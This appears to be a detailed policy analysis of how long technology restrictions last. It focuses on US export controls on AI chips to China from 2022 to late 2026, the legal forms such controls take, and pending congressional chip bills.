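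Maas's essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) covers many more cases in less depth. It notes that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. Other examples include weather weapons, radiological "death dust" and nuclear-powered aircraft. Maas concludes that restraint has been more common than rational self-interest would predict. However, many of these projects ended because of cost, doubts about feasibility or bureaucratic infighting. Maas finds real concern about risks, treaties or public opinion in only a few, so most of the cases are weak evidence about whether fear leads states to give up a technology.

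Both surveys were searches for examples of restraint, and AI Impacts then chose promising cases to study, so neither survey shows how often restraint lasts. Cases can also stop being examples of restraint after being listed. AI Impacts' list of plausible but uninvestigated cases included landmines in October 2023, less than two years before the withdrawals began.

### What separates lasting bans from short ones

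Five features might explain why some bans last longer. The ratings below are judgements, and "yes" means the feature should help the ban survive.

| Restriction | Record so far | Cheap substitute | Visible harm | Low military value | Few producers | Scientists' support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Held and tightened | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human cloning | Held | Partly | Partly, in animals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
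| Supersonic flight | Held for 52 years | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Divided |
| Modified crops | Effect mostly held | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nuclear power | Varies by country | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Divided |
| Landmines | Lost most members bordering Russia | No | Yes | No | No | Little role |
| Gain-of-function research | Three years, later revived | Partly | Disputed | Partly | Yes | Divided |
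| Recombinant DNA | Seven months | No | No | Partly | No | Yes, then withdrawn |

The record best fits the explanation that bans last when the technology has low military value and an acceptable substitute. The four most durable restrictions, at the top of the table, reduced governments' military strength only slightly, and most people could do without the banned product. They also involved fairly few producers, which made enforcement easier.

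Visible harm is a poorer guide to whether a ban will last. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, 84 percent of them civilians, but Russia's neighbours still left the mine ban treaty because they had come to fear Russia more than mines. Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops have lasted for decades, although no one has proven that the crops injured consumers. Scientists' support for a ban matters most at the start, when few other people understand the technology, but scientists can withdraw it as quickly as they give it.

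These comparisons can suggest explanations but not test them. Five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways, but there are only eight cases, chosen because they are well known. The features also tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which one matters. Anyone rating the cases already knows how each turned out, and the ratings are open to dispute. A supporter of the landmine treaty could reasonably rate it a success, and counting nuclear power separately for each country would give several different results.

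### Where AI chips and AI development stand

A government that limits its own AI development gives up a possible military advantage, as members of the landmine treaty did. Export controls on AI chips instead protect a government's advantage over a rival, so high military value gives it a reason to keep them. But high military value also increases what the rival will offer to have the controls lifted, as with ZTE.

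The replacements for CFCs cooled refrigerators without destroying ozone, whereas a Chinese-made chip that replaces an Nvidia chip provides the computing power that the control was meant to deny. The AI equivalent of a CFC replacement would be a system that provides most of the economic benefit with much less danger. Narrow systems for tasks such as drug design might do this in some industries, but developers would still have a strong incentive to build more general ones.

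Few companies make AI chips, which makes the chips easier to control. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a plan that depends on this, in which officials track chip production so that new chips go only to monitored data centres. AI development is less concentrated, particularly once a developer has published a model that others can copy.

AI safety planners worry most about people losing control of very capable systems, a harm that is still largely a forecast. Korzekwa notes that opponents of nuclear power and challenge trials still cite decades-old disasters and scandals, so a serious AI accident could strengthen support for limits. It might also lead to a poorly designed ban, or persuade governments that they need better AI of their own for defence.

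AI scientists are divided, and Korzekwa doubts that a research taboo like the one on geoengineering would work for AI now that so many people have built careers in it. Maas adds that AI lacks other features that have helped restrain technologies in the past, such as a long development path with no profitable products along the way, or a single institution in charge.

AI limits may also need higher compliance. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as risky as one, and eliminating 99 percent of ozone-depleting chemicals was enough for the ozone layer to start healing. If a single AI system could cause a global disaster, as Korzekwa warns, a ban that worked as well as the Montreal Protocol might still fail.

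## What has happened to AI chip controls since 2022

The US government tightened its controls on AI chips eight times and loosened them twice between October 2022, when they began, and early December 2026. It also stopped applying two of the rules it had added and later repealed one of them. It has never dropped the basic requirement for a licence to send the fastest chips to China.

| Date | Event | Coding |
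|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First rule on advanced chips and chipmaking tools | Tightening |
| October 2023 | New thresholds catch chips that Nvidia had redesigned for China | Tightening |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more foreign-made equipment | Tightening |
| 15 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule sets worldwide licensing and controls some model weights | Tightening |
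| 16 January 2025 | Chip factories must check their customers more closely | Tightening |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell its H20 chip to China | Tightening |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Non-enforcement |
| July 2025 | Government promises licences for the H20 | Loosening |
| 30 September 2025 | Restrictions on listed companies extend to their subsidiaries | Tightening |
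| 10 November 2025 | BIS suspends the subsidiaries rule, now until 10 January 2027 | Non-enforcement |
| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case licensing for H200-class chips | Loosening |
| 19 November 2026 | Licences for data centres serving Chinese companies, and for five more countries | Tightening |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule | Reversal |

Non-enforcement means that the government declines to apply a rule without repealing it, either by announcement or by formal suspension. In July 2025, officials agreed to grant licences for the H20 but kept the licence requirement, so the table counts the decision as a loosening, although many people would call it a reversal.

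The count leaves out guidance, corrections, controls on chip-design software and the listing of individual companies. It also leaves out a faster route that BIS created in October 2024 for pre-approved foreign data centres, because BIS was not trying to stop those buyers.

### Closing gaps, 2022 to early 2025

A year after the first rule, BIS extended its controls to the A800, Nvidia's weaker chip for China, with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023). The rule dropped the data transfer limit that Nvidia had designed the A800 to meet and relied mainly on a measure called total processing performance (TPP).

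A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. It performs half as many 16-bit operations, but each counts double, so the TPP is the same. The A100 has a TPP of about 5,000. The 2022 threshold of 4,800 was already based on weighting operations by their number of bits.

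Like the old MTOPS rating for supercomputers, TPP is a theoretical maximum that leaves out how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory. Nvidia made use of this when it designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. The H20 has a TPP of only about 2,400, but its memory is faster than that of the H100, then Nvidia's leading chip, so it is good at running trained models.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, in its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*. The following month it added checks for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Each of these rules dealt with a weakness in an earlier one, and until then BIS had not retreated from any of its chip controls.

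### When did the Diffusion Rule end?

BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. The rule sorted countries into tiers, limited how much computing power many of them could import, and controlled the weights of some advanced AI models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy of the model. The control covered only closed-weight models, whose developers do not publish the weights.

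The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave companies 120 days to comply with the rule. In May 2025, just before that period ended, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, attributes the decision to protests from industry and from US partners and allies. BIS promised a replacement but did not formally remove the rule until 19 November 2026.

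The Diffusion Rule therefore lasted about four months if non-enforcement counts as its end, and 22 months if only formal removal counts. The estimated hazard rate for this one case is more than five times as high with the first date as with the second. At the end of 2025, an analyst who counted only formal repeals would have recorded the rule as censored, meaning still in force when last observed, after almost a year, even though no company had ever had to comply with its main requirements.

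A safety plan should use the earlier date, because the rule stopped offering any protection then. The later date still mattered to exporters, because some of the rule's provisions had restated or replaced older ones, and Morrison Foerster notes that companies did not know whether those were still valid.

The uncertainty may have affected chip sales. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes an enforcement gap of about 18 months that may have let foreign units of Chinese companies buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence. On 31 May 2026 BIS stated that such sales required one. Trump administration officials disputed that there had ever been a gap. If there was, BIS's statement was a tightening that the table leaves out.

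### Chips in the trade talks

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, citing the risk that buyers would use it in a supercomputer. Nvidia warned investors that it might lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and commitments. In July the company announced that the government had promised to grant licences.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets, which car and weapons makers need and which come mostly from China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also lobbied President Trump in person. In August the government agreed to grant the licences in return for 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue from the sales.

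A control on chip-design software ended in much the same way. BIS imposed a licence requirement on the leading suppliers in late May 2025 and lifted it in early July, after the US and China reached an understanding on rare earths.

The subsidiaries rule covered far more than chips. The US government keeps lists of foreign companies that Americans may not supply without a licence, but a listed company could often buy through a subsidiary that was not on a list. From 30 September 2025, the rule automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. China responded in October with much wider controls on rare earths. Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of that month and agreed a truce. On 10 November, BIS suspended the rule for a year, six weeks after issuing it.

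The suspension is still in place. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States obtained only a short extension of the truce, according to CNA's *Five takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi in Washington* (2026). BIS then extended the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the new date to the truce. China also extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 US entities for two months from 10 November. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that this followed from the latest round of trade talks.

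BIS suspended the subsidiaries rule rather than repealing it, so the rule will return in January unless officials act again. Inaction usually keeps an existing policy in force, but here it would restore a suspended one. But officials have already extended the suspension once, and they can do so again without asking for public comment.

### The H200 decision

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the US government would take 25 percent. He said he had told Xi, who responded positively. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the chips come from Taiwan and must pass through the United States for testing, so a presidential order in January 2026 put a 25 percent tariff on such chips as they enter the country.

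The licensing rule followed on 15 January. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (Federal Register, 2026). AMD's MI325X also qualifies. The bandwidth limit restricts a feature that TPP does not measure and that had made the H20 useful.

The volume cap applies to each product separately. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to customers in the United States, it could apply to send up to half a million to China and Macau. Exporters must also certify that the sales won't delay American orders or take up factory capacity that US customers need. BIS expected only about 100 more licence applications a year, but a single application can cover a large shipment.

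Case-by-case review is available only for shipments from the United States to buyers in China or Macau. Officials still presume denial for shipments from other countries and for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. A Chinese company may therefore find it easier to get an H200 in China than at its data centre in Malaysia.

BIS said its reason was to preserve US technological superiority and the security benefits of leading in AI. That doesn't explain why sales to a rival would help, and supporters of the sales usually defend them on commercial grounds. The payment gives the government a financial reason to continue the sales, which may make it harder to return to the old policy.

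The ceiling of 21,000 is more than four times the 2022 threshold. Part of the rise only kept pace with technology, since chips had become much faster. But the decision looks more like a retreat than an adjustment, because it offered Chinese buyers chips they could not otherwise get lawfully, and officials would have had little reason to cap the volume if they thought the chips no longer mattered.

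### The rule of 19 November 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could usually rent the advanced chips they could not buy. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export. For example, a data centre in Singapore could buy Nvidia chips and let a Chinese AI developer train a model on them.

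The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts this practice. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places.

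The limit of 12,000,000 TPP equals roughly 760 H200 chips, which are rated at about 15,800 each, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which are rated at about 36,000. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, so the threshold covers any serious attempt to train one.

The rule adds together the processing performance of data centres that share resources over a network, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between sites. Suppose a company runs two linked sites, each renting 400 H200s to the same Chinese developer. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, but the combined total is about 12.7 million, so the supplier needs a licence.

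Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement also applies when a data centre changes its use, for example by reassigning chips it bought for European customers to Chinese customers. It adds that the rule has no minimum share of American parts, so a controlled chip is still covered when it is built into a foreign-made server.

Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to suggest products and posts, on the grounds that they don't pose the same threat.

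The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with headquarters or a parent in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report the sales. BIS can add more countries, and it threatens import restrictions and other penalties against governments that tolerate evasion. Foundries also have fewer ways to show that a customer's advanced chip falls outside the controls.

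The same document removes most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. BIS never enforced that control, but anyone counting on it to slow the spread of powerful models has formally lost it. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept some parts of the rule, including the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made advanced chips. The five added countries had been in the rule's middle tier, so the government brought back a version of the old licensing for them on the day it repealed the original.

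BIS issued the document as an interim final rule, which took effect at once, and will accept comments until 19 January 2027. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. Raising the threshold would be an easy way to loosen the rule later. It would also be easy to justify, because 12,000,000 TPP will correspond to fewer chips as each chip gets faster, just as the 1992 supercomputer limit came to cover office desktops.

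Officials and reporters gave different reasons for the timing. In its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS presented the rule as bringing remote access into line with existing limits on shipping chips. Unusually, the release also states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

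In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called the move the first policy response to the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Huang. Leaks that month had revealed his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Huang resigned at the request of Nvidia's board but was chief executive again by the end of the month.

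Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of 2 December 2026, describes the wider context of the scandal. The Democrats had just won the midterm elections, partly by attacking the influence of large technology companies. Reports then emerged that the Commerce Department had paused its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. On 23 November the department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its restricted list. The gap in the rules had existed for years, so the scandal and the election probably explain the timing better than any new discovery about remote access.

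### The argument over selling to China

Supporters of looser controls, including Huang, argue that restrictions push China to build its own chips sooner. They say that if Chinese developers keep using American chips, American companies keep the revenue and the United States keeps a source of leverage. This is close to Lewis's argument about export controls in general, but adds that China's dependence on American chips is itself useful.

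China's dependence on American chips gives the United States leverage only if China stays dependent and the United States is willing to cut off supply. Rhodium Group describes Beijing as trying to give up American chips to become self-reliant, which casts doubt on whether the dependence will last. The H20 episode also casts doubt on American willingness, since the US government cut off supply and then restored it within about three months.

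Opponents of loosening the controls, including the AI developer Anthropic, argue that the next few years matter far more than the ones after. They expect AI systems to do more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and think a lead in computing power could then become decisive. They argue that chips sold now would help China during that period. Some opponents also want leading American developers to slow down for safety reasons, and say this is possible only if China slows down too.

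The debate over chip controls depends mainly on how suddenly recursive self-improvement would change things. If it gives the leader a decisive advantage within months, even briefly loosening the controls could be harmful. If its effects are gradual, the commercial case for selling chips is stronger, and so is the concern that controls will drive China to build its own. Rhodium Group thinks AI can't yet build its successors without human help but may be close to it. The two companies at the centre of the debate both have an interest in the outcome, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who want them.

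Rhodium Group also estimated how much the choice would matter by comparing the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies.

| Policy | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Deals that let Chinese companies rent from large American cloud providers | 7 times | 3 to 5 times |
| Strict enforcement and an end to H200 licences | 12 times | 5 to 17 times |

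The estimated US lead in 2030 depends on how many chips China makes itself. If Chinese production grows slowly, the lead would be 17 times under strict controls and 5 times under a looser policy. If it grows quickly, the lead would be 5 times under strict controls and 3 times under a looser policy. The effect of policy is easier to predict for 2027 than for 2030. Rhodium Group considers a muddled path between the two policies the most likely outcome.

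### Two readings of the record

Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend of BIS expanding the controls since October 2022, though "in fits and starts". The controls have been tightened eight times and loosened twice, which supports this view. So does the November rule, which dealt with the largest remaining gap.

But a count of rules doesn't measure their strength. The H200 decision could give China more computing power than several of the tightenings denied it. Half a million H200s would have a combined TPP of about 7.9 billion, 660 times the threshold at which a foreign data centre now needs a licence. Rules that the government soon stopped applying also count in full.

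| Tightening | What happened next | Time until it weakened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rule | Loosened for H200-class chips | 39 months |
| October 2023 rule | Loosened for H200-class chips | 27 months |
| December 2024 rule | Still in force | 24 months so far |
| Diffusion Rule | Not enforced, then repealed | 4 months |
| Foundry checks | Tightened further | Almost 23 months so far |
| H20 licence requirement | Loosened | 3 months |
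| Subsidiaries rule | Suspended | 6 weeks |
| November 2026 rule | In force | About 2 weeks so far |

Five of the eight tightenings were later weakened, over a total of about ten control-years. The H200 decision weakened two of the five, so there were four separate decisions to weaken controls. All four came in the eight months between May 2025 and January 2026, with none in the 31 months before or the ten months since, so an average rate is a poor guide to any particular year.

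The other reading is that the government trades chip controls away whenever talks with China require it. This fits the H20 and the subsidiaries rule well, since officials tied both decisions to agreements with Beijing. It partly fits the H200 decision, which Trump presented both as something he had discussed with Xi and as a source of revenue. It doesn't fit the Diffusion Rule, which the government dropped because companies and friendly governments objected.

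A change of president also explains only some of the retreats. They all happened under Trump, but he had imposed the H20 requirement and the subsidiaries rule himself. Presidents often undo their own executive orders too.

The bargaining view faced a harder test on 19 November 2026, when Trump met Xi in Shenzhen and the data-centre rule took effect. A government that always put the talks first would have delayed the rule. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) listed the truce deadline and new export controls among the main issues before the meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the two sides left their disputes over AI chips unresolved. But ten days before the meeting, BIS had extended the suspension of the subsidiaries rule, so the government was conceding on one control while tightening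 another.

The White House may also have wanted a new restriction that it could trade away in the next round of talks, although the evidence about Huang, Congress and the Treasury suggests that domestic politics mattered more. According to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), analysts thought that Trump had gained little from three summits with Xi that year, which gives him a reason to seek a deal.

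The two readings fit different parts of the system. The licence requirement for the fastest chips has stayed in place for 50 months, under two presidents and through several rounds of talks. Recent additions have been much less secure. The government made four between January and September 2025, and it stopped applying or loosened three of them within about four months. So far, the record gives fairly good support to a plan that needs China to be unable to buy the newest Nvidia chips, but not to one that needs every current restriction to stay in place.

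By early December, the US had not backed away from the November rule. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said on 29 November that controls would tighten if officials confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). Members of Congress were also preparing legislation. *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026) reported that analysts worried the new curbs and an unfinished tariff deal would strain the truce.

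The next few months should help show which reading is right. The suspension of the subsidiaries rule ends on 10 January 2027, comments on the data-centre rule close on 19 January, and existing data centres need licences by 17 February. If the government extends the suspension again and raises the 12,000,000 TPP threshold as part of a deal, the bargaining view will look much stronger. If the subsidiaries rule returns and BIS refuses most of the licences, the retreats of 2025 will look more like interruptions.

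## Does the legal form of a control decide how long it lasts?

BIS was able to suspend the subsidiaries rule six weeks after issuing it because Congress didn't have to agree. Many supporters of chip controls therefore want Congress to write them into law, and some AI safety proposals call for a treaty. The opposing view is that a control lasts as long as enough powerful people want it, whatever its legal form.

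### What it takes to undo each form

| Form | Who can end it | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Company commitment | The company's managers or board | Publish a new policy |
| Executive order | The president | Sign another order |
| Export-control rule | BIS, often on White House instructions | Publish a new rule |
| Most other agency rules | The agency | Propose the change, consider public comments and give reasons that satisfy a court |
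| Federal statute | Congress and the president | Pass a bill in both chambers, usually with 60 of 100 senators, and sign it or override a veto |
| Treaty | In US practice, the president | Give notice, often six or twelve months ahead |

Most agency rules are fairly hard to repeal. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, because officials had not adequately explained their decision. Export-control rules are easier to repeal because the Export Control Reform Act exempts them from the usual comment procedure and from most court review. A rule on chip exports is therefore almost as easy to undo as an executive order.

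Treaties are harder to make than statutes but can be easier to leave than statutes are to repeal. Two-thirds of the Senate must consent before the United States joins a treaty, yet presidents have withdrawn from several without asking Congress. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the country would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences since 1972, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. Congress can try to prevent such withdrawals, as it did in 2023 with a law that forbids presidents to leave NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. No court has ruled on whether such a limit is constitutional.

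A treaty's controls on AI would therefore last longer in the United States if Congress also passed a law to carry them out. If a president then withdrew from the treaty, the law would remain until Congress repealed it. The other members would still lose their assurance about what the United States would do next, which is usually the reason for having a treaty.

### Satellites and supercomputers

In the late 1990s, Congress wrote two export controls into annual defence acts less than a year apart. Both responded to fears that American technology was helping the Chinese military, but one lasted far longer than the other.

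The first President Bush began moving commercial communications satellites off the State Department's munitions list, which treats goods as weapons, and President Clinton completed their move to the Commerce Department's looser list in 1996. In February that year, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed seconds after launch, and engineers from US satellite companies helped investigate. Critics said the engineers' advice could also improve Chinese missiles.

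Congress responded in the defence act of October 1998, which returned commercial satellites and their parts to the munitions list from March 1999. Satellites became the only goods placed on that list by statute, and so the only ones a president could not remove.

The new law was expensive for the industry. Foreign customers needed State Department approval even for small parts and technical discussions. A European manufacturer began advertising satellites with no controlled American components, and China launched several of them. American companies lost market share, but demand also collapsed when the telecoms boom ended, so it is hard to say how much the law cost them.

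In June 2009 the House passed a bill that would have let the president move satellites back to the Commerce list, but the Senate didn't act on it. The Defense and State Departments reported in April 2012 that most communications satellites could move without harming national security. Congress restored the president's authority in the defence act of January 2013, almost 14 years after the control took effect. Officials finished the new rules for most satellites in November 2014.

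The 2013 act kept one part of the old policy. It bars exports of satellites and related items to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism, and bars launching them from those countries. Commerce applies the ban to foreign satellites that contain any controlled American parts. The president may waive the ban case by case after notifying Congress.

The supercomputer provisions in the defence act for 1998 required exporters to notify the government before sending a computer rated above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country such as China. If officials objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The Commerce Department also had to check on the computers after delivery. But the president could raise the threshold without congressional approval by sending Congress a justification and waiting 180 days, a period Congress later cut to 60.

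By early 2002 the threshold was 190,000 MTOPS, 95 times the original figure. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that many in Congress thought the president's notices did not clearly assess the security implications, and that many critics considered the post-delivery checks ineffective. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the provisions. Repeal would have made little difference to most exporters, because few of their computers were still fast enough to be covered.

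Congress had fixed an outcome for satellites but only a procedure for supercomputers. The satellite control was not substantially loosened for almost 14 years, while the supercomputer threshold was first raised within two. The technology explains part of the difference, since a permanent limit of 2,000 MTOPS would soon have covered office desktops, and satellites had no comparable problem. But similar Congresses passed both statutes for similar reasons, so what a statute lets officials change seems to matter at least as much as whether there is a statute.

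### AI rules outside export control

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, required developers to tell the government about very large training runs and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, when he rescinded 78 Biden orders and memoranda. The reporting requirement ended, but the government's AI Safety Institute continued with a new name and a changed mission. The institute had staff and working relationships, which made it harder to discard than an instruction to companies.

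The European Union's AI Act is much harder to change. The European Commission must propose an amendment, and the European Parliament and a large majority of member governments must accept it. One amendment went through this process in about eight months. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, it took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants. Most of those duties had been due to start six days later and will now start in December 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products will start in August 2028.

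The same amendment also made the Act stricter by banning AI apps that produce sexualised images of people without their consent, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026. The postponed duties were expensive, and the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready. The new ban affected few established businesses and dealt with a harm that hardly anyone defends.

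Colorado passed a law in May 2024 to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it but asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. They tried in a special session in August 2025, failed to agree on a new version, and moved the start from February to June 2026 instead. The delay gave the law's opponents another regular session to seek changes. In May 2026, before the law took effect, legislators repealed it and replaced it with a narrower one that starts in January 2027.

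A company can change its own commitments more easily than any of these governments can change a law. In September 2023 the AI developer Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause even if other developers did not, arguing that the world could end up less safe if a careful developer stopped while others continued. A California law in force since January 2026 lets large developers make such changes but requires them to publish their safety policies and explain any major change within 30 days.

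| Measure | Form | What happened | Time from adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Company policy | Dropped | 29 months |
| US order on AI | Executive order | Revoked | 15 months |
| Colorado AI law | State statute | Start delayed by five months, then repealed and replaced with a narrower law | 15 months to the delay, 24 to the repeal |
| EU high-risk duties | EU regulation | Start postponed by 12 to 16 months | About 24 months |

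The company promise had the weakest legal form of the four controls but lasted longest before anyone weakened it. This doesn't show that company promises are durable, because four well-known cases of weakening can't show how often weakening happens. The kind of weakening matched legal form only in part. The executive order and the company promise ended outright. EU legislators only delayed their law, but Colorado's repealed theirs before it took effect and replaced it with a narrower one. If a safety plan needs protection in a particular year, a delay covering that year is as bad as a repeal.

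### What the chip bills would fix in law

In December 2026 Congress was preparing to attach three chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. *Tech* (2026), a July news item on Senator Jim Banks's website, reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced versions of all three with bipartisan support. On 3 December Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*), and congressional leaders expected to release the full defence package within days.

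Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, which makes it a good way to get a control into law. It also gives opponents a regular chance to loosen one. Congress tightened the satellite controls in one year's defence act and relaxed them in another's.

#### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The Senate version of the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April by three Republicans and three Democrats, sorts data-centre chips into two classes. Officials would have to refuse every licence to send a "restricted" chip to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba, or to a company based in one of them. This class covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 or more, and chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The lower limit for newer chips would prevent Nvidia from designing a chip just below 21,000 and selling it to China.

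The second class, "covered" chips, includes older chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 and chips with fast memory. Officials could license these, but would first have to send Congress the application and wait 30 days. They would also have to certify that the sale would not help the Chinese military or reduce the American lead in computing power.

Nvidia's H200 is below the higher limit of 21,000 and went on sale before 2026, so it would fall in the second class. BIS chose that limit in January 2026 when it opened the way for H200 sales. The bill would therefore write much of the loosened policy into law, rather than restore the near-ban of 2022. Senator Jim Banks's office, in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), describes the bill as codifying President Trump's restrictions on the most advanced chips.

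The bill would, however, cancel existing licences for covered chips and require officials to refuse new ones until two weeks after the Commerce Department sends Congress a national AI strategy. The strategy would have to assess whether China would cut its own chip production if it could buy American chips, a main question in the debate over H200 sales. The clause requiring the strategy sets no deadline, so Commerce could shorten or prolong this temporary ban by choosing when to submit it.

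Starting 24 months after Commerce submitted its strategy, BIS could change the thresholds for both classes if it consulted Congress, found no harm to national security and won a majority vote of an interagency committee. *Tech* reported that negotiators had shortened the ban on the most advanced chips from two years to 18 months. If they kept the bill's structure, the control would resemble the satellite law for 18 months and the supercomputer law after that. If the act passed in December 2026 and Commerce submitted its strategy a month later, officials could raise the thresholds from July 2028, so Congress would have fixed them for only about a year and a half of a five-year plan.

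The earlier House version, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), would let Congress block a licence by passing a joint resolution within the 30 days. This safeguard is weak because the president can veto the resolution, and a president whose own officials approved the licence probably would. Congress has the same power over arms sales and has never used it to stop one. In 2019 it passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and President Trump vetoed all three.

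Both versions would also loosen the controls by letting American companies that meet certain security standards send chips to their own data centres in most other countries without a licence. The House version would require these companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

Faisal reports that the package also has language against Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. BIS restricted this practice by rule in November, and a future BIS could drop that rule without asking Congress. The House has passed a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend export-control law to cloud computing. IST expects that the bill would give BIS a clearer legal basis for regulating foreigners' use of chips inside the United States.

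#### The Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act

The Chip Security Act is meant to catch smuggling. It would require exporters to build security measures into the supply chain, which could include location trackers, on-site audits or legal attestations, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). Trackers and attestations provide very different levels of protection, so much would depend on which measures BIS chose.

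The budget office estimates that BIS would need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. Congress would have to provide that money separately, so it could pass the law, never repeal it, and still leave BIS without the staff to apply it.

Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking machines, as an attempt to write semiconductor controls into law. As introduced in the House, the *MATCH Act* (2026) would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching controls. If they didn't, the United States would extend its own rules to their companies' exports. Officials could delay this once, by up to 90 days. They could lift the extended controls on an ally that complied, but would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its rules.

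Negotiators have since softened the bill. Faisal reports that under the revised text, companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas the original would have required officials to refuse it. ASML expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China.

The House text would also expire after five years. BIS could keep similar rules under its existing powers, but it would no longer have to. An expiry date reverses the usual advantage of a statute, because opponents could end the statutory requirement just by blocking its renewal.

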